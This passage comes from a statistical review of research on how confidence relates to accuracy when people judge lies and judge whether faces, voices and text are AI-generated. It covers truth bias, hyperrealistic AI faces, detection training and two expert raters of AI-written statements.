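The 12 studies re-analysed in 2022 had an average of 235 participants. At 16 answers each, that is about 3,750 judgments per study, enough to find the difference that theory predicts if participants were right 54% of the time. If they were right 51% of the time, the predicted difference would be much smaller, and each study would have had only about an 11% chance of finding it. All 12 together would have had about a 70% chance.

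The two findings can both be right. Smith and Leach's prediction applies to the extent that people can tell lies from truths, and if the judges in the 12 studies could barely do so, theory predicts the null result that Volz and colleagues found. That result shows that confidence was of no practical use for those clips, but it can't show that people lack insight into their judgments of lies, because an ideal judge would have produced much the same result. A fair test of insight would need material on which judges are right at least 60% of the time, and few experiments have reached that accuracy.

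The numbers in the table are also optimistic. M-ratio is typically about 0.8 in perception experiments. If it were the same in lie detection, the difference would be only about 0.8 times as large, and a researcher would need about 5,500 judgments instead of 3,500.

Pooling everyone's raw ratings would also raise the number of judgments needed. If 46% of the variation in confidence comes from people's habits and is unrelated to accuracy, the researcher would need roughly 6,500 judgments at 54% accuracy, even with ideal insight.

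A single misleading sender can hide part of the difference too. Suppose 200 judges all rate the same 16 clips. On 15 of the clips, confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and judges are right 54% of the time. The other clip shows a nervous but honest sender. Three quarters of the judges feel sure about it, but only 30% are right, whether they feel sure or not. That one clip makes the sure answers 1.4 points less accurate than the unsure ones overall, which is almost a third of the difference the researcher is looking for.

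### Truth bias and confidence

DePaulo and colleagues also found that judges were more confident when they answered "truth", whether or not the sender was honest. This can make higher confidence seem linked to higher accuracy, or even to lower accuracy, when the judge has no evidence.

Suppose a judge sees 100 truths and 100 lies and answers "truth" to 60 of each. The judge feels sure about two thirds of the "truth" answers and a quarter of the "lie" answers. The confidence-weighted score gives sure answers three times the weight of unsure ones.

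| | Right when sure | Right when unsure | Accuracy | Confidence-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful clips | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 70% |
| Lies | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40% | 30% |
| All clips | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| "Truth" answers | 40 of 80 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 50% |
| "Lie" answers | 10 of 20 | 30 of 60 | 50% | 50% |

On truthful clips alone, confidence seems to predict accuracy very well, because the judge was right 80% of the time when sure and 40% when unsure. On lies alone, higher confidence seems to predict lower accuracy. Both patterns arise entirely because the judge tends to feel surer when answering "truth".

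*Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (2019) found that judges' accuracy went with higher confidence when the interviewee was telling the truth and with lower confidence when the interviewee was lying. Truth bias could produce both results even if people have no insight into truths and no delusions about lies.

The last two rows of the table show why researchers should separate the answers instead of the clips. The judge's "truth" and "lie" answers were each right half the time, whether the judge was sure or unsure, so the confidence ratings contained no information about whether the judge was right.

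Separating the answers matters even more when lies and truths are not equally common, because the same habit then inflates the overall score. If this judge saw 150 truths and 50 lies, confidence-weighted accuracy would be 60% and ordinary accuracy 55%, even though the ratings would still contain no information.

In Bond and DePaulo's review, 343 of the 384 groups of judges saw equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines their data, focusing on truth bias and the implications of this even split. Outside the laboratory, most statements may well be true. With nine truths for every lie, a judge who recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies would be right in 91% of "truth" answers but only 12% of "lie" answers. Such a judge could reasonably feel surer when answering "truth".

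People feel surer about "truth" answers than "lie" answers, although "truth" answers are slightly less reliable when an experiment uses equal numbers of lies and truths. Bond and DePaulo calculated that 55.8% of "lie" answers were right in such experiments, compared with 54.1% of "truth" answers.

Signal detection theory can explain this without assuming that people are irrational. A judge who recognises 61% of truths and 47% of lies has a d′ of about 0.2 and a criterion about 0.18 standard deviations above the midpoint. If confidence depends on how far the evidence is from the criterion, the judge will be more confident in "truth" answers, because their evidence is 0.87 standard deviations away on average, compared with 0.74 for "lie" answers. But some of the clips that a truth-biased judge labels "truth" are more likely to be lies than truths.

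People may also have social reasons to claim less confidence in a "lie" answer than they feel. Bond and DePaulo argue that calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar, a serious accusation that people are reluctant to make.

The bias toward believing statements was stronger than usual in the 2023 data. Judges believed 71% of the true statements and 69% of the false ones. Whether a statement was true explained 16.8% of the variation in accuracy, far more than anything about the judge. A judge who believes nearly everyone will be right or wrong mainly because of which clips they happen to see.

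### Judging children

Adults judge whether children are lying about as accurately as they judge other adults, even though young children often give themselves away. *Detecting Deception in Children* (Gongola, 2016) combined 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged children aged 3 to 15. Some children lied about peeking at a forbidden toy, and others described an event that had never happened to them. Adults were right 54.3% of the time.

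Seventeen of the experiments reported how confidence related to accuracy. The average correlation was 0.068, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.136, and single experiments ranged from −0.09 to 0.287. Gongola suggested that something about communicating with children might improve both confidence and accuracy. The evidence for a difference between judging children and judging adults is weak, because the 0.04 from the 1997 meta-analysis is well inside the interval and the adults were no more accurate with children than judges are with adults.

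The published version of the meta-analysis advises adults not to treat confidence as a strong sign of accuracy. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* quotes its conclusion that the relation is "meager at best". The advice is sensible for anyone deciding whether a child is telling the truth about abuse. However, a correlation of 0.068 does not necessarily mean that judges have poor insight into their own accuracy. Even for an ideal judge with a d′ of 0.2, the correlation between the strength of the evidence and whether each answer is right is only about 0.06. If the experiments compared judges' averages instead, the correlation still could not have been much higher, because judges differ so little in ability.

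### Interviewers and single judgments

In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, the judges questioned the suspects themselves, and the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.47 (p = 0.028). The 95% interval for this correlation is about 0.06 to 0.74. The result is based on about 96 judgments, because only 22 interviewers took part and they averaged 4.36 interviews each.

A correlation of 0.47 would require large differences in skill. Each interviewer conducted so few interviews that luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Even if confidence matched ability perfectly, their true accuracy would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to produce that correlation. Interviewers may differ that much in how well they question suspects, but truth bias could also have contributed. The interviewers correctly judged 71% of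 innocent suspects and 40% of guilty ones, so an interviewer who felt sure that people were honest and happened to meet mostly innocent suspects would have been both confident and accurate.

Dando, Buchanan and Maras (2026), in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, collected only one judgment from each of 201 autistic and 193 non-autistic adults. Each person watched one interview, about three and a half minutes long, with someone who had witnessed an argument. The experiment used four interviews, two truthful and two deceptive. Overall, 52.3% of the judgments were right.

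The autistic participants were more confident than the non-autistic participants (an average of 6.6 out of 10 compared with 5.3) but less accurate (47% compared with 58%). Most of the difference in accuracy came from the deceptive interviews, which 74% of autistic and 56% of non-autistic participants believed. Pooling the two groups' answers could have made confidence look misleading even if it was informative within each group.

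Dando and colleagues accounted for the groups in their analysis and found no significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. But with 394 judgments, they would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting the difference expected from ideal judges with 54% accuracy. Because each person answered only once, they also could not compare a person's more confident answers with that person's less confident ones.

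The amount of detail in the interviews was a usable clue to who was lying. The truthful witnesses gave 24 and 27 separate pieces of information, while the liars gave 11 and 12. Participants rated the truthful accounts as more detailed, at 6.5 out of 10 compared with 4.5 for the deceptive ones. But each participant judged only one interview and had nothing to compare it with, and most of those who judged a liar's interview still believed it.

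## Experiments on telling AI-made content from human-made content

People often do little better than chance at recognising AI-made content, just as they do at detecting lies. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and drew 34 accuracy estimates from them. Only eight were reliably above 50%, and one was reliably below.

| Content | Estimates | Reliably above 50% |
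|---|---|---|
| Voices | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 7 | 3 |
| Text | 24 | 2 |

One of the two exceptions for text came from readers of Hungarian stories, who correctly judged whether the author was a human or an AI 66% of the time. The other came from a small study of conversations with avatars. Women who knew they might be talking to a chatbot were right 85% of the time, but those who had no warning were right only 52%.

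"Reliably" here means that the 95% confidence interval around the estimate excludes 50%. Ramos also writes that 17 of the studies reported a "lack of confidence" that people can beat chance. Both phrases describe the strength of the statistical evidence, not how sure the judges felt.

The count of eight is probably too low, because Ramos calculated the intervals from the number of people in each study and ignored how many answers each person gave. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people judged 40 voices each and were right 54% of the time. The paper's interval is 53% to 55%, which is clearly above chance. Ramos's method would give 47% to 61%, which includes chance, so the result would not count. Still, an advantage of four points has little practical use.

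Recognition rates also vary widely between generators. According to Ramos's table, participants in *What you see is not what you get anymore* recognised 64% of AI-made images overall, but only 29% of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev. The same paper cites a much larger study, in which 50,444 people recognised 76% of synthetic photographs and 74% of authentic ones.

Ramos's review includes no studies of video. It does cite a 2021 experiment whose title says people cannot detect deepfakes "but think they can", though video generators have changed a great deal since then.

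### Confidence in faces and voices

Some AI-made faces are easy enough to identify for a fair test of people's insight. Ivory and colleagues tested 172 young adults on both faces and voices. Half of the faces were photographs and half came from Adobe Firefly. Half of the voices were recordings and half were clones made with an ElevenLabs tool.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) used faces from an older generator. Each face came with advice, supposedly from a person or an AI system, that was wrong half the time. In both experiments, people rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every answer.

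| Material | Judges | Items each | Accuracy | d′ | How well confidence separated right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly faces | 172 | 40 | 65% | 0.85 | AUROC2 of 0.59 |
| ElevenLabs voices | 172 | 40 | 54% | 0.20 | AUROC2 of 0.48 |
| Older AI faces, with advice | 295 | 80 | 66% | about 0.8 (from accuracy) | meta-d′ of about 0.1 |

For the Firefly faces, people gave their right answers an average confidence rating of 3.83 and their wrong ones 3.51. An ideal judge with a d′ of 0.85 would have an AUROC2 of about 0.64 on a finely graded scale. The judges' AUROC2 exceeded the chance level of 0.50 by roughly two thirds as much as the ideal judge's would.

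The results for voices are harder to interpret because two measures conflict. AUROC2 was 0.48, significantly below 0.50, and Ivory and colleagues conclude that people were often surer of their wrong answers. But the same people's average confidence was significantly higher for right answers (3.83) than for wrong ones (3.74). Unless a few unusual judges produced that difference, AUROC2 should have been slightly above 0.50. Even an ideal judge would reach only about 0.53 at this level of accuracy, so the safest conclusion is that people's confidence about voices carried almost no information about whether they were right.

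People did not lower their confidence for the harder task. Their average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.74 for faces and 3.79 for voices, although accuracy was 11 points lower for voices. People who were confident about faces were usually confident about voices too, with a correlation of about 0.8. As in lie detection, a judge's average confidence seems to be mostly a personal habit. These ratings are not probabilities, so they cannot give a calibration curve.

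The people in Pearson and colleagues' experiment were as accurate as those who judged the Firefly faces, but their confidence barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Their meta-d′ was about an eighth of their d′. The advice they received may help to explain this. On average, people agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of advice and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones, so they were right on 64% of the answers that matched the advice and 70% of the answers that went against it. Anyone who felt surer when the advice agreed with them was more confident in answers that were slightly less likely to be right.

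Judges also differ more in their skill with AI faces than with lies. Accuracy on the Firefly faces had a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, and luck alone would produce about 7.5 points over 40 faces. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 9 points for differences in skill, compared with about 4 for voices and one or less for lies. A study of 250 people in Ramos's review also found that some were consistently better than others at spotting AI faces.

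Ivory and colleagues found no significant correlation (about 0.15) between people's skill with faces and their skill with voices. This is weaker evidence of separate abilities than it seems, because with only 40 items in each test, luck would limit the correlation to about 0.35 even if the two skills were identical.

None of these experiments used text. The closest study that did is *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), which tested memory. In it, 184 people wrote down ideas and short explanations, some with a chatbot's help, and a week later tried to recall which were their own. They rated their confidence in each answer, and overestimated their accuracy by 12% for the ideas and 6% for the explanations. Remembering who wrote a sentence is a different task from recognising a stranger's use of AI, so people's confidence could be more or less accurate in the second task.

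### AI faces that look more real than photographs

Some AI faces look more real to people than photographs do, an effect that psychologists call hyperrealism. Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, studied it at the University of Florida with 147 people, who each saw 80 faces while lying in a brain scanner. Half were photographs, and half came from StyleGAN2, a generator released in 2020. The researchers had removed AI faces with obvious flaws by hand. After looking at each face for three seconds, people rated how likely it was to be real, from 0% to 100%. These were the average ratings:

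| Age of judges | Photographs | AI faces |
|---|---|---|
| 18–37 | 52% | 54% |
| 60–89 | 52% | 63% |

Both groups rated the AI faces as significantly more real than the real ones, by a much wider margin in the older group. In University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why*, Natalie Ebner, who led the research, says people are "worse than just guessing". This describes the older group better than the younger one, whose average ratings for AI and real faces differ by less than three points.

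Brier scores support Ebner's description. If every judge had given exactly their group's average ratings, the Brier score would have been 0.31 for older judges and 0.26 for younger ones, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The real scores must have been higher, and therefore worse, because any spread of ratings around these averages raises the score.

Some judges are neither skilled nor guessing, because hyperrealism misleads them. Suppose a judge sees enough difference between AI and real faces to reach a d′ of 0.5, but takes signs of AI for signs of a real person. The judge's d′ is then −0.5. The table compares this misled judge with a skilled judge and a guesser, assuming none of them prefers either answer. In the confidence-weighted score, each answer in the more confident half counts three times as much as an answer in the other half.

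| | Skilled judge | Guesser | Misled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the surer half of answers | 66% | 50% | 34% |
| Accuracy on the less sure half | 54% | 50% | 46% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy | 63% | 50% | 37% |
| AUROC2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Share "known", by the correction for guessing | 20% | 0% | −20% |

Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the misled judge's score, because someone guessing on 200 faces would get 80 or fewer right only about 0.3% of the time. The correction for guessing breaks down here, since it gives −20% as the share of answers the judge knew, which is impossible. M-ratio gives the strangest result, because d′ and meta-d′ are both −0.5 and their ratio is therefore 1. A researcher who reported only M-ratio would credit this judge with ideal insight.

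PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) reports an experiment by Katie Gray and her colleagues with StyleGAN3, a generator from 2021. People with ordinary face recognition caught only 31% of the AI faces, and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, caught 41%. These low scores alone do not prove that the faces misled people. A bias towards answering "real" could also produce them, so researchers need the answers for real faces as well.

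*Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 125 people judged 200 faces and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. People were overconfident, and super-recognisers had only a modest advantage. The psychologist Amy Dawel, quoted in UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), thinks experience with popular AI tools gives people false confidence because the most advanced face generators are more realistic than those tools.

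Hyperrealism does not extend to every newer generator. Ivory and colleagues' judges called 74% of the photographs real but only 43% of the Firefly faces. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026), which did not use StyleGAN2 either, found that people correctly classified about 65% of AI faces and about 65% of real ones. The StyleGAN results are therefore a poor guide to AI faces in general. But the 29% for FLUX.1-dev shows that newer images can also be very hard to recognise, and even that generator dates from 2024.

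### Training people to read the signs correctly

People who misread useful evidence might improve quickly if they learn what it means. Dawel's team at the Australian National University tried this with 45 people in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026). The study drew on earlier evidence that people see AI faces as more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

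The training did not tell people to look for these differences. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* that they first sorted faces into real and AI-made. They then worked through six blocks of 96 trials, in which they learned whether each face was real and rated it on qualities such as symmetry or attractiveness. Finally, they sorted faces again. The test faces had not appeared in the training, so people could not succeed by remembering them.

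All 45 people improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. Only the best came close to 100% after training, so the average before training must have been below 50%, which is what hyperrealism would produce. Starting that low also helps explain the size of the gain, because a misled judge who is right 40% of the time could reach 60% just by reversing every answer.

A control group that took the test twice showed that practice could not explain the improvement. A team in Canada then repeated the training with new people. In *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, MacLaurin (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour. For someone who started at 40%, this could mean a rise to almost 70% if the figure is in percentage points, or to only about 52% if it is a relative increase. One of the Canadian researchers said that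 people there improved "just as much" as in Australia, which suggests percentage points.

Confidence rose with training, and Dawel and colleagues report that it was appropriately calibrated to accuracy only afterwards. They call this metacognitive insight, but calibration alone is weak evidence for it. A judge who always says 75% would become perfectly calibrated if training raised accuracy from 40% to 75%, but the ratings would still have no resolution. To show better insight, AUROC2 would need to rise by more than the gain in d′ predicts.

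ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says that the team has tested the training only on StyleGAN faces, so its effect on other AI faces is unknown. Ivory and colleagues' judges rated Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the photographs, the reverse of the pattern for StyleGAN faces. Someone who had learned to treat a forgettable face as a sign of AI could therefore do worse on Firefly faces than before the training.

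Teaching people to look for visible flaws has had smaller effects. Among the 184 participants in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, those who had training improved by 3.7 percentage points. They became better at recognising AI faces but worse at recognising real ones, so part of the change probably came from being more willing to answer "fake".

The same problem affects the more impressive results from Gray's experiment. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* reports that after five minutes of training, people with ordinary face recognition caught 51% of the AI faces, up from 31%. But they also called 49% of the real faces fake, so they still could not tell the two kinds of face apart, with an overall accuracy of 51% and a d′ of about 0.05. Trained super-recognisers did better, catching 64% of the AI faces and calling 37% of the real ones fake,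 for a d′ of about 0.7.

The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes another short training programme that was still effective 20 days later.

### Two raters who were almost never wrong

A few people recognise AI-written text far better than average. Ramos's review includes a 2025 study by Goodman and colleagues, in which two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme looked for AI-written personal statements. Their accuracy was 97% and 99%.

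Luck cannot explain these scores. An accuracy that rounds to 99% requires at least 67 statements, because a single mistake among fewer would bring the score below 98.5%. The chance of guessing at least 66 out of 67 correctly is less than one in a billion billion. The two raters also agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If half the statements were AI-written and the raters made their few mistakes on different ones, kappa would be exactly 0.92.

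Selecting lucky guessers in a search for talent also could not have produced the scores. Even if the researchers had picked these two people from the 12,000 in the search for lie-detection wizards, they would not have expected anyone to score so well by guessing.

This result is nevertheless missing from Ramos's eight estimates above 50%. Ramos's method counts the two people instead of all their answers, which gives an interval from about 33% to 100%. The review treats a study of two expert poets the same way, although that study's evidence is much weaker. Both poets identified the AI-written poem, but if each was choosing between two poems, two people guessing would both be right one time in four.

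How far the raters' skill extends is much less certain. If the AI-written statements all came from one model and similar instructions, they may have shared a phrase or structure that gave them away. Raters could then recognise 50 such statements by noticing that one feature. A lie-detection test would have a similar problem if all the statements came from one person.

Experience with a type of document does not seem to be enough to tell whether AI wrote it. In other studies in Ramos's review, 17 readers of medical school applications were right about personal statements 56% of the time, and 20 experienced surgeons were right about research manuscripts 54% of the time. Familiarity with AI may matter more. Zindulka and colleagues note that people are usually close to chance at identifying AI-generated text, particularly if they do not use AI regularly.

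Researchers could test the two raters on new statements written by several models, including some that people had edited to hide the use of AI. Harder material would also produce enough mistakes to make confidence ratings useful.
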